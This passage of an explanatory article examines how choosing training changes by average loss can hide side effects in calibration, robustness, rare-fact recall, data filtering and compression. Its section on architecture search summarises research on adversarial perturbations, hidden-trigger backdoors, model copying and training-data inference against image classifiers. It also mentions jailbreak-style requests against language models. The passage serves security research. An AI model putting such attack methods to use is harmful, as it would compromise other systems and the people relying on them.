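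These networks passed over about 50,000 images roughly 25 times, which encourages overconfidence that a single pass over a large corpus should mostly prevent. Morosini and colleagues leave language models to later work. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, tracked calibration in small GPT-2 models over 3,000 training steps. As the models grew more confident, ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 on text like the training data and from 0.033 to 0.040 on news articles. The rise appeared with all five random seeds, but it was tiny on the familiar text. Durai also followed only one training recipe, so the study does not compare recipes.

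Few comparisons of language-model calibration control for loss. The theory and the broad survey by Nakkiran and colleagues make a large effect on the calibration of short, direct answers unlikely. A small effect is still possible, as is a larger one on long or unfamiliar text.

### What later training does

Later training can change calibration far more than these differences between optimizers. Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses cross-entropy, but reinforcement learning usually rewards answers that are right or that a judge rates highly. Suppose a model estimates an 80 percent chance that an answer is right. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives that answer 80 percent of the time, but reward is highest if it gives that answer every time, which raises its measured confidence to 100 percent.

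Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version fine-tuned on examples were fairly well calibrated. The version trained further with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour answers that a judge preferred, was significantly worse calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* also reports notable overconfidence in four open models after training on preferences. In long text, Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers uncertainty but raises the loss on human text. They also found that the largest models went from too uncertain before tuning to too certain after it.

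Developers can also make calibration a goal of reinforcement learning. *CALIBER* did this with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. Its ECE was lower than the strongest rival method's on all four benchmarks with the smaller model and on three of the four with the larger. A developer who measures calibration at this stage can therefore correct some of the harm from pretraining without knowing which change caused it.

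## Robustness to unfamiliar and hostile inputs

A model is robust if it keeps working on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers call it distribution shift when inputs differ by accident, for example because a user types "recieve" or rain blurs a photograph, and an adversarial attack when someone alters an input to cause a mistake.

Researchers measure robustness to a shift by averaging a model's results over the new inputs, and robustness to an attack by looking for the worst result an opponent can cause within some limit, such as changes too small for a person to notice. Suppose a classifier copes with 999 of 1,000 possible small alterations to a photo. An alteration chosen at random will fool it once in 1,000 tries on average, but an attacker who can find the remaining one will fool it every time. A change to a training recipe could therefore make a model much easier to attack without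 changing its average result on damaged photos. Validation loss is an average over ordinary inputs, so it should track robustness to shifts better than robustness to attacks.

### How a program chooses an architecture

The best-documented case of selection making models easier to attack comes from neural architecture search, in which a program, rather than a person, designs the network. Most popular methods search for a cell, a small arrangement of operations, and build the network by stacking copies of it. Each connection in a cell applies one operation, such as a convolution, which detects a pattern in small patches of the image, pooling, which summarizes a patch, or a skip connection, which passes the signal on unchanged.

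Training every possible cell would cost far too much. DARTS, one of the best-known methods, instead puts all the candidate operations on every connection at once and mixes their outputs. Each operation o has an adjustable score αₒ, and its share of the mixture is:

share of o = exp(αₒ) / (sum of exp(α) over all the candidates)

If a skip connection scores 1, a convolution 0.5 and pooling 0, their shares are 51, 31 and 19 percent. The search alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights to lower the training loss and adjusting the scores to lower the validation loss. At the end, each connection keeps only the operation with the largest share, which is the skip connection in this example.

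In principle, DARTS should fully train the ordinary weights before it compares two sets of scores, but to save time it takes only one training step. It therefore selects on the validation loss of networks that are far from fully trained. Karpathy's autoresearch also judges changes early, after five-minute training runs.

### Ten search methods and seven hand-designed networks

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, tested whether networks found this way are easier to attack. They took the designs produced by ten search methods and seven designs made by people, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. One of the ten methods picked cells at random from the same menu of operations, so it serves as a control. They trained all 17 networks with the same settings, for 600 passes over the data, on three collections of small photos. On ordinary test photos the searched networks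 did as well as the others or better:

| Photos | Hand-designed: range | Hand-designed: mean | Searched: range | Searched: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1–96.8% | 96.4% | 96.7–97.2% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9–81.0% | 79.2% | 77.4–81.7% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet32 (60 classes) | 62.3–73.9% | 69.6% | 72.2–76.8% | 74.9% |

The researchers then altered 1,000 test photos very slightly to try to make each network name a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded against the searched networks more than 90 percent of the time when the target was the class the network rated second most likely, and more than 75 percent of the time when it was the class rated least likely. The attacks succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks on all three collections. This gap narrowed when the attacker could make larger changes, because nearly every attack then worked on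 every network. The gap also appeared when the attacker could see only a network's answers and not its weights.

The searched networks tended to fail on the same photos. Attacks succeeded against seven searched networks on more than 300 of the 1,000 photos, but against seven hand-designed networks on fewer than 10. This comparison may overstate the difference because there were only seven hand-designed networks in total, but more than seven searched ones.

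Four other attacks gave broadly similar results:

- **Wrong training labels.** With a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training labels scrambled, the searched networks lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones, on average.
- **Hidden triggers.** An attacker tampers with a network so that it misreads any image carrying a certain pattern. On CIFAR-10 this worked nearly 100 percent of the time on most searched networks, and cost them less than 3 points of accuracy on normal images.
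- **Copying.** An attacker trains a copy on a network's answers. When the copy was a DenseNet, its mismatch with the original was 1.05 to 1.12 for two searched networks and 1.25 to 1.51 for two hand-designed ones.
- **Identifying training photos.** An attacker guesses whether a network trained on a given photo. On CIFAR-100 the guesses were close to chance for hand-designed networks, with a score of about 0.5, and more than 0.05 higher for searched ones.

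In the tests with hidden triggers and training photos, the random network did not follow the pattern that the other searched networks shared. Its cells were drawn at random from the same menu of operations, so if the menu caused the extra vulnerability, this network should have been as vulnerable as the rest. The result suggests that selection was the cause. The other nine methods work in different ways, some by simulated evolution and some by gradients, yet their networks shifted in the same direction. That looks more like a correlated response than an accident of each search, which should have made some networks unusually robust.

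### Why fast learners may be easier to attack

Pang and colleagues blame judging candidate networks before they are fully trained. Suppose network A is 70 percent accurate when the search evaluates it and would reach 96.9 percent if fully trained, while network B is at 60 percent and would reach 97.1. The search picks A, and over many such choices it will favour networks that learn quickly at the start.

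A smooth loss and low gradient variance make a network learn quickly. When the loss is smooth, the gradient changes gradually as the weights move, so a step expected to lower the loss usually does. When gradient variance is low, different training examples produce similar gradients, so a small batch gives a reliable estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Before training, the searched networks had less than a hundredth of the gradient variance of the hand-designed ones. Their variance grew during training, while that of the hand-designed networks hardly changed.

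An attacker who alters an image also needs a gradient, but with respect to the pixels, not the weights. The researchers prove that if the weights in every layer are normalized, a loss that is smooth in the weights is also smooth in the pixels. So the smoothness that helps an optimizer find good weights in few steps should also help an attacker find a damaging alteration in few steps. Similar reasoning applies to the other attacks, since a network that fits its data easily will also fit wrong labels easily, and a smooth function can be copied with fewer queries.

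The shape of the searched cells fits this account. They were wide and shallow, averaging fewer than three operations along the longest path, and each had one to four skip connections. People invented skip connections to carry gradients through deep networks, and they work equally well for the gradients an attacker uses.

The difference in vulnerability is better established than its cause, because the two groups of networks differ in many ways besides smoothness and variance. A search that fully trained every candidate but was otherwise identical would settle the question of cause, because it would change only how early the program evaluates candidates. The attempts at a remedy come closest to such a test.

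### What the remedies cost

Pang and colleagues tried two changes to DARTS. The first made its cells deeper, which a developer can do by rewiring the cell or by training candidates longer before judging them, for instance for five steps instead of one. The second replaced skip connections with convolutions. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Altered image, easy target | Altered image, hard target | Hidden trigger | Identifying training photos (0.5 is chance) |
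|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper cells | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

Each modification helped, and the two together helped most, but an attacker would still succeed far more often than not. Training candidates for longer also slows the search, and the modified networks were less accurate. They were also less resistant to wrong training labels than the original, especially those with deeper cells. The researchers suspect that a deeper cell has more trouble fitting both correct and wrong labels. A developer who adopted the modifications after testing them only on altered images would have introduced this side effect without measuring it.

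The usual defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers. After it, some searched networks, including DARTS, were about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed ones, but others, such as DrNAS, remained less accurate and less robust. So a developer can't always rely on later training to erase the difference.

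Other work partly confirms the finding. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also compared searched with hand-designed networks. The searched networks were clearly more robust to simple attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they did much worse against stronger attacks. On larger datasets and harder tasks, the hand-designed networks were more robust to all three attacks tested, as long as no adversarial training had been applied. A developer who tested only a simple attack on a small dataset would have wrongly concluded that searched networks are more robust in general.

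*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search method that adjusts the architecture to lower the loss on both ordinary and attacked images, so it selects directly for robustness as well as accuracy. After adversarial training, the resulting networks were both accurate and robust, and the advantage carried over to harder tasks. The best designs used very different cells at different depths of the network, which a method that repeats one cell throughout can't find. These results are some evidence that automated search doesn't have to produce fragile networks. They don't conflict with the 2021 study, because none of the searches in that study selected for robustness.

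All these networks classify small images. Language models face different attacks, mostly cleverly worded requests, which developers try to block with safety tuning after pretraining. But the general mechanism doesn't depend on images. A loop that selects for fast learning may favour whatever makes a model easy to adjust, which can help anyone who wants to adjust it.

### Loss-to-loss scaling laws

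For accidental shifts, the largest study of language models suggests the opposite. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's loss on one kind of text determines its loss on another, regardless of how the model was trained. They measured more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

For a given recipe, the two losses follow a curve that researchers call a shifted power law:

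L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on this data could reach on them, and K and κ are constants fitted to the measurements. Suppose E_x and E_y are both 2, K is 2 and κ is 0.5. A model with a loss of 2.81 on web text should then have a loss of 2 × √0.81 + 2 = 3.8 on science questions. If a better recipe lowers the loss on web text to 2.64, the loss on science questions should fall to 3.6.

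If a change of recipe moves a model along its curve, the loss captures the effect of the change, but if it moves the model onto a different curve, it has affected performance on the other text in a way that the first loss doesn't show. The researchers trained models from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time, and also included publicly downloadable models. They used five collections of general text for validation and nine question sets for testing, covering common sense, school science and academic subjects.

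Changing the training data moved models onto clearly different curves. Even removing duplicate documents from one corpus, the Pile, shifted the curve slightly. The tokenizer made a small difference. The architecture made very little, although the two main ones compared process earlier tokens quite differently. Llama, a transformer, uses all of them directly, while Mamba stores a running summary of them. Model size, the length of text the model processes at once and the optimizer settings made almost no difference.

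Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose data carefully and can tune everything else for efficiency. If they are right, many changes chosen by loss have no side effect on ordinary performance when inputs differ from the training data. Earlier research on image classifiers found much the same. Accuracy on new kinds of photos closely followed accuracy on familiar ones, and diverse training data was the main way to raise the first relative to the second.

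The optimizer results cover only the settings of AdamW, and none is about Muon. The researchers varied the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. They also tried plain Adam, but those runs mostly failed to converge and they left them out. They mention that growing a model during training, by starting with few layers and reusing them to build a deeper model, does move models to a different curve. It's unclear how many other techniques would do the same. Models that used the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them also lay off the main curve, and the researchers didn't find out why.

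### What average task loss can hide

The study directly compares models at matched loss. For each of three corpora, it trained a Mamba and a Llama model of about 420 million parameters on roughly 8 billion tokens. Each pair tied in loss on held-out text from its own corpus.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on held-out text from the same corpus | School science, easy (ARC-Easy) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Average of five test tasks |
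|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The averages support the main claim. Moving from FineWeb-Edu to C4 changes the average by 0.7 to 0.9, while changing the architecture on the same data changes it by at most 0.16. Individual tasks support the claim less well. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46 on the easy science questions, which means Mamba gave each token of the right answers about 1.6 times as much probability as Llama did, on average. A slightly smaller pair trained on the same corpus had a gap of 0.36 in the same direction, so the difference is probably not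 due to chance. But Mamba doesn't seem to have a general advantage, because Llama did better on the same questions when the models were trained on C4.

The better architecture for school science depends on the data, and averaging over tasks and corpora largely cancels the effect. A gap of this size would also be hard to see on a curve fitted to checkpoints from all of training, since the loss falls by several nats over a run.

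The tests also measure loss only on the correct answer, so two models on the same curve can differ in how often they are right. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the strongest wrong answer 0.20, while another gives them 0.35 and 0.40. The second model has the lower loss but picks the wrong answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reasonably chose this measure because accuracy is noisy in small models.

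The test questions are in well-written English with no typing errors, and nobody wrote them to mislead a model. They differ only mildly from web text. If underspecification leaves a model's behaviour undetermined on stranger inputs, or on kinds of token too rare to affect an average, these tests would not show it.

### Muon on damaged photos and misspelled text

Two studies from 2026 partly fill the gap on Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S, and two sizes of GPT-2. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet photos with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. They tested the language models on web text with typing errors added by inserting, dropping or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with its keyboard neighbour.

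| Model and test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged photos | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged photos | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, perplexity on misspelled text (lower is better) | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 354 million parameters, perplexity on misspelled text | 33.6 | not tested | 31.9 |

In the photo experiments, "Adam" means AdamW. The language models were trained without weight decay, which makes the two identical. Muon did best in every row, though its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is hardly larger than the variation between runs, and GPT-2 Medium had only one run per optimizer. SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18 but lost to it on ViT-S, so testing an optimizer on one architecture may not show whether it helps or hurts robustness on another.

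Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same model, data and amount of training and tuned its learning rate separately, but they didn't compare models at equal loss. Developers adopted Muon because it reaches a lower loss on the same budget. For the smaller GPT-2, the two perplexities on misspelled text correspond to a loss difference of about 0.047 nats. If the Muon model was also 0.047 nats better on correctly spelled text, then typing errors raised both models' loss equally, and Muon's features are no more robust in that sense. The reported results for damaged photos and misspelled text don't include scores on the clean versions, so readers can't subtract any advantage Muon has there.

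The researchers also measured the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. When the margin is larger, it takes more noise to change the top answer. But Morosini and colleagues attributed Muon's overconfidence on test images to very large margins.

A second measurement was effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a layer uses to represent its inputs. If qᵢ is the share of the total strength that lies along direction i, then:

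effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90 and 10 percent give 1.4. Averaged over layers, the effective rank for ViT-S was 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam, and for the small GPT-2 it was 16.0 and 11.1. For GPT-2 Medium it was 29.7 and 28.3, so the difference had almost disappeared. This comparison used one run per optimizer, but it is a reason to be careful about extending the result to models thousands of times larger.

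Loss is matched only in a mathematical part of the study, which proves a result for a very simple classifier. The classes come in groups, as golden retrievers and beagles are both dogs. Each input has a component of strength a that it shares with its group and a component of strength b of its own, where b is at least as large as a, and every group contains n classes. The classifier has one layer, and all the optimizers run without momentum and in infinitely small steps. Let ρ be how strongly the trained classifier separates the groups relative to how strongly it separates classes inside a group. Then:

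ρ for Muon = √(1 + a²n/b²)

ρ for Adam = 1 + an/b

With a = b and 100 classes per group, ρ is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Both classifiers can reach the same loss, but Adam's does so mainly by separating groups, such as dogs from cars, and separates classes within a group, such as retrievers from beagles, less than Muon's does. Adam's margin is therefore smaller, because the highest-scoring wrong class is usually in the same group as the correct one. The proof covers every loss between zero and the loss from random guessing, provided there are many groups and many classes in each.

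This is the cleanest demonstration that two optimizers can produce different models at exactly the same loss. It doesn't measure how large the effect is in a real network, where Adam uses momentum and trains many layers.

### Muon and the bias towards simple solutions

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, start from the same fact, that Muon strengthens weak directions, and look for harm. They analyse networks in which every layer is a plain matrix multiplication, so that the whole network amounts to a single matrix. Training builds this matrix out of patterns of different strengths. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and takes a time proportional to 1/s to get started on a pattern of strength s. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate, so that after time t the learned part of each is:

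learned part = min(t², s)

With two patterns of strength 4 and 1, the simplified Muon finishes learning the weaker one at t = 1 and the stronger one at t = 2. Gradient descent learns the stronger pattern well before the weaker one, and in between it has a simpler solution that uses only the stronger pattern. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It slows gradient descent because progress nearly stops between patterns, and Muon is fast partly because it lacks this bias.

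The effect of losing the bias depends on which patterns are strong. Researchers added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the answer, and trained a small network on the images. They then tested it with the pixel removed or moved to indicate the wrong digit. A network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for a long time before it began to use the pixel, while one trained with Muon began to use both early. When the pixel was faint, SGD's best accuracy without it was higher than Muon's. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, SGD relied on it and Muon did better. The same crossover appeared when only 90 or 95 percent of the training images had the pixel.

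This corrects the claim in some earlier work that simplicity bias always makes spurious clues more dangerous. The comparison uses each network at the point where it scores best on the test without the pixel, and doesn't match the networks on loss.

In a second experiment, the networks did match closely on training loss. The task had seven input sources and seven kinds of output, which the network connected through a shared middle layer. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to translate these into one fixed set of answers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of source and output, and the networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both learned those 14 perfectly. The SGD networks also got the other 35 right because they had found the common rule, and their middle layer used about four directions, as many as the task needs. The simplified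 Muon networks had memorized the pairs one by one and failed on the rest, which a developer could not have seen from the training loss.

The third experiment used a small transformer and is weak evidence about language models. The model learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. In steps of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The researchers then tested steps of −2, which the model had never seen. It handled these almost as well as steps of 2 when trained with SGD, but did badly when trained with Muon. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy, added layer normalization, or added the usual feed-forward layers. Practically every large language model uses all three. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step.

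Dragutinović and colleagues note that Adam also loses gradient descent's simplicity bias, which matters most for the switch developers actually made, from AdamW to Muon. If both optimizers lack this bias, replacing one with the other can't remove it, though they may still differ in how much of it they lose. Large models don't train stably with plain SGD, so returning to it isn't currently practical.

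### How these findings can all hold

Muon's advantage on misspelled text is consistent with the loss-to-loss curves. A model that is 0.05 nats better on clean text should also be better on misspelled text, and if the second improvement is the size its curve predicts, the model has only moved along that curve. Even if some of the improvement is a separate effect of Muon, that part is smaller than the 0.46-nat difference on one task that averaging hid in *LLMs on the Line*.

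The two Muon studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that Muon learns many features at once. This helps when damage to an input removes some of those features. A classifier that recognizes a dog by its outline, fur and ears can cope with a photo too blurred to show the fur. It does harm when one of the extra features is a misleading clue that a slower optimizer would have picked up later, or when one shared rule would have worked better than several separate ones. Web text surely contains both situations, so the net effect in a large model is hard to predict and its sign could differ between corpora. In the earlier calculation of 50 rounds of selection, a correlation whose sign changes with the data would produce less steady drift than one with a constant sign.

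More generally, models with equal loss can behave differently because their loss can come from different kinds of error. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, trained a one-layer model to imitate a fixed teacher and split its loss into two parts. One part arises because the model isn't yet confident enough, the other because it points in a slightly wrong direction. With SGD the two parts shrank at almost the same rate. With Adam the first shrank roughly as the square root of training time, and the second barely shrank at all. Two runs can therefore have the same total loss with different proportions of the two parts, and only the error in direction changes the model's top answer.

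When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the best loss fell at the same rate for SGD, Adam and Muon, roughly as one over the cube root of the number of examples. Their experiment shows that optimizers can reach similar losses in different ways, but it measured only loss, so it doesn't show which way produces the more robust model.

The security study differs from the others because it measured the worst case. The networks found by search were at least as accurate as the others, and would probably have looked fine in any comparison of averages. A finding that architecture hardly affects average loss on new text is therefore little evidence that it hardly affects vulnerability to attack. For mild, accidental shifts, the evidence supports relying on loss, at least while the training data stays the same.

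## Abilities that an average loss hides

An average over tokens can hide damage, just as an average over tasks hid the gap between Mamba and Llama on school science questions. Suppose a new architecture raises the loss by 0.5 nats on 1 percent of tokens and lowers it by 0.01 nats on the other 99 percent. The average changes by:

0.01 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0049 nats

The developer keeps the change because the average loss has fallen. But the loss on the affected tokens has risen by 0.5 nats, so the model now gives the right token only about 61 percent of the probability it gave before (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). The developer would keep the change even if this increase were nearly twice as large, because the average would rise only if the affected tokens got worse by more than 0.99 nats.

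If those tokens are scattered at random through the text, few users will notice. But if they all depend on one ability, such as repeating an account number from several pages earlier, the model has lost much of that ability.

### Cheaper attention and exact recall

In a standard transformer, an attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it has read. The key works like a label, and the value carries the information. To predict the next token, the layer compares a query with every stored key and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. This allows precise recall, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

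Linear attention saves computation by adding everything to one table of fixed size, called the state:

new state = old state + key × value

output = state × query

Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 2), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), adds (6, 8), so the state becomes (11, 10) and the same query now returns 11. Standard attention would keep the three entries separate. Newer kinds of linear attention reduce this interference by letting old entries fade or by correcting them, but a fixed-size state still has limited capacity.

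By 2023, several architectures that used less compute than attention nearly matched it on loss. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models to find out where the remaining gap came from. They picked out recall tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same text but was rare in the training data. In a text that mentions Tim Rice twice, for example, the second "Rice" is a recall token. Recall tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap. The table gives the loss in nats for three models of about 360 million parameters.

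| Architecture | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on most tokens but far worse at recall. Attention's average loss was only 0.03 nats lower, and RWKV needed 31 percent less computation, so a developer might well have chosen RWKV. Making the model bigger was a poor way to fix recall, since an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

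Arora and colleagues attribute the poor recall to filters that stay fixed after training. Such a filter sets how much the model draws on a token at a given distance, such as nine places back, but the distance to the right name changes from sentence to sentence. These architectures had passed earlier artificial recall tests, which had one question per text and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens.

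Linear attention has improved, and a model with worse recall can now have the lower average loss. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared standard attention with four kinds of linear attention in models of about 340 million parameters. Kimi Delta Attention was the best of the four.

| Held-out tokens | Share of all tokens | Loss compared with standard attention, in nats |
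|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 98.3% | −0.02 |
| Recall tokens, earlier mention 1–511 tokens back | 1.4% | +0.07 |
| Recall tokens, earlier mention at least 512 tokens back | 0.3% | +0.33 |

Weighted by these shares, the average loss is about 0.018 nats lower with Kimi Delta Attention. A developer selecting on loss would choose it and would also save computation on long texts, where its recall is weakest.

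The size of the state doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A single linear layer trained only on recall, with a state as large as those in the language models, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 stored pairs. Ordinary text does little to train this ability because so few tokens depend on it. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences in the training text and gave extra weight to tokens that a longer context helps to predict. Doing this for the last fifth of training closed the long-distance gap with standard attention trained in the ordinary way, but it made general predictions slightly worse, so a developer who selected on average loss would probably reject it.

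### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax had a similar problem with benchmarks. Its Text-01 model was a hybrid that mixed layers of linear and full attention. Sun, the company's head of pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the popular tests of knowledge, mathematics and long texts. But at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but nobody knew whether the tests would still predict performance in a bigger model. In 2025 the company released M2 with full attention in every layer.

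MiniMax had also tried sliding windows for M2, which restrict some attention to the most recent tokens. In its technical report on the M2 models, MiniMax (2026) gives the scores after pretraining:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Word extraction from 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
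| Word extraction from 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation from English, using material in the prompt (MTOB) | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Someone who ran only the first three tests would have concluded that sliding windows did no harm. However, MiniMax converted models it had already partly trained with full attention. Sun thinks the patterns a model uses to find earlier text form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards, so a model with sliding windows from the start might do better. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sliding-window hybrid that matches or beats full attention once its layers can learn to pay little attention to any token. Sun says the lack of this feature didn't cause the problem at MiniMax.

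Many developers have since kept some standard attention. Raschka, in *Attention mechanism distribution*, lists 15 open models that combine it with linear attention, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers for each standard attention layer to match a transformer's recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that combining them helps because linear layers handle knowledge and very short contexts well, but attention is needed to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back. MiniMax moved to a sparse form of attention for its next model, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

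### Rare facts under Muon

As a side effect, Muon seems to help models learn rare facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a small language model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. With either Adam or Muon, the model soon answered almost perfectly about the people who appeared often. It was much more accurate about the people who appeared rarely when trained with Muon than with Adam, and its results varied less between runs.

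Wang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model in which every fact adds its own pattern to a matrix of weights. In an example with 10,000 facts, 2,000 account for 80 percent of the training examples, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one and contributes 16 times as strongly to the gradient. A step of gradient descent large enough to give the common facts a probability of 90 percent gives the rare facts only about 0.02 percent, twice the probability from guessing. A simplified Muon evens out these contributions, so a step that gives the common facts about 90 percent does the same for the rare ones. A simplified Adam can learn the facts as evenly as Muon or very unevenly, depending on how the network represents them.

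The experiment with invented people did not compare the models at equal loss. When the researchers trained a model of the same size on web text, its loss after 10,000 steps was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam, so part of Muon's advantage on rare facts may come from being further along in training. The researchers did compare optimizers at equal loss in the one-layer model, where Muon learned the facts more evenly than gradient descent did, but the comparison with Adam again depended on the representation.

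Learning rare facts sooner is probably one of the ways Muon lowers the loss. If so, this benefit and the lower loss have a shared cause, and the benefit should recur wherever developers use Muon, although its size in a large model is unknown. Learning some rare facts, such as a person's private phone number, is undesirable.

### Whose text a quality filter removes

Most of the web is poor training material, so developers filter it. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in each document to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web. The more a page resembled the first group, the more likely it was to enter the training data.

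Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored slightly higher. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of 1 point, and all the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14 percent of the variation. The score also had little to do with truth, because articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones.

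Many newer filters look for educational value. A large language model rates sample pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model trained on those ratings scores the rest of the web, as *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes. Such filtering can help. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), further training on filtered Romanian text gave consistently better results than training on unfiltered text.

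A filter can also select for something irrelevant. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that one classifier tended to rate short texts as high quality because of the reference set it was trained on. The GPT-3 filter had the opposite bias. Doubling the length of a school article raised its score by 9 points.

The clearest measurements of whose text filters remove concern African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove it than mainstream white English. African American Language made up 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009 percent in the strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu, a 200-fold difference. Both figures are rough, because they rely on software to detect the dialect, and when native speakers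 checked documents it had flagged in another corpus, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The two corpora also differ in ways other than filtering.

If the validation text comes from the same filtered corpus as the training text, the loss almost certainly won't reveal the problem. Only 0.0009 percent of documents are in this dialect, so a loss one nat higher on each of them would raise the average by about 0.000009 nats. Deas and colleagues measured the corpora, not the models trained on them, so their results don't show how much worse a model becomes at understanding these speakers.

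### Uneven damage from pruning and quantization

Developers also shrink models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied both in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate real effects from chance.

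| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Classes with a significant relative change, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| Quantized to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

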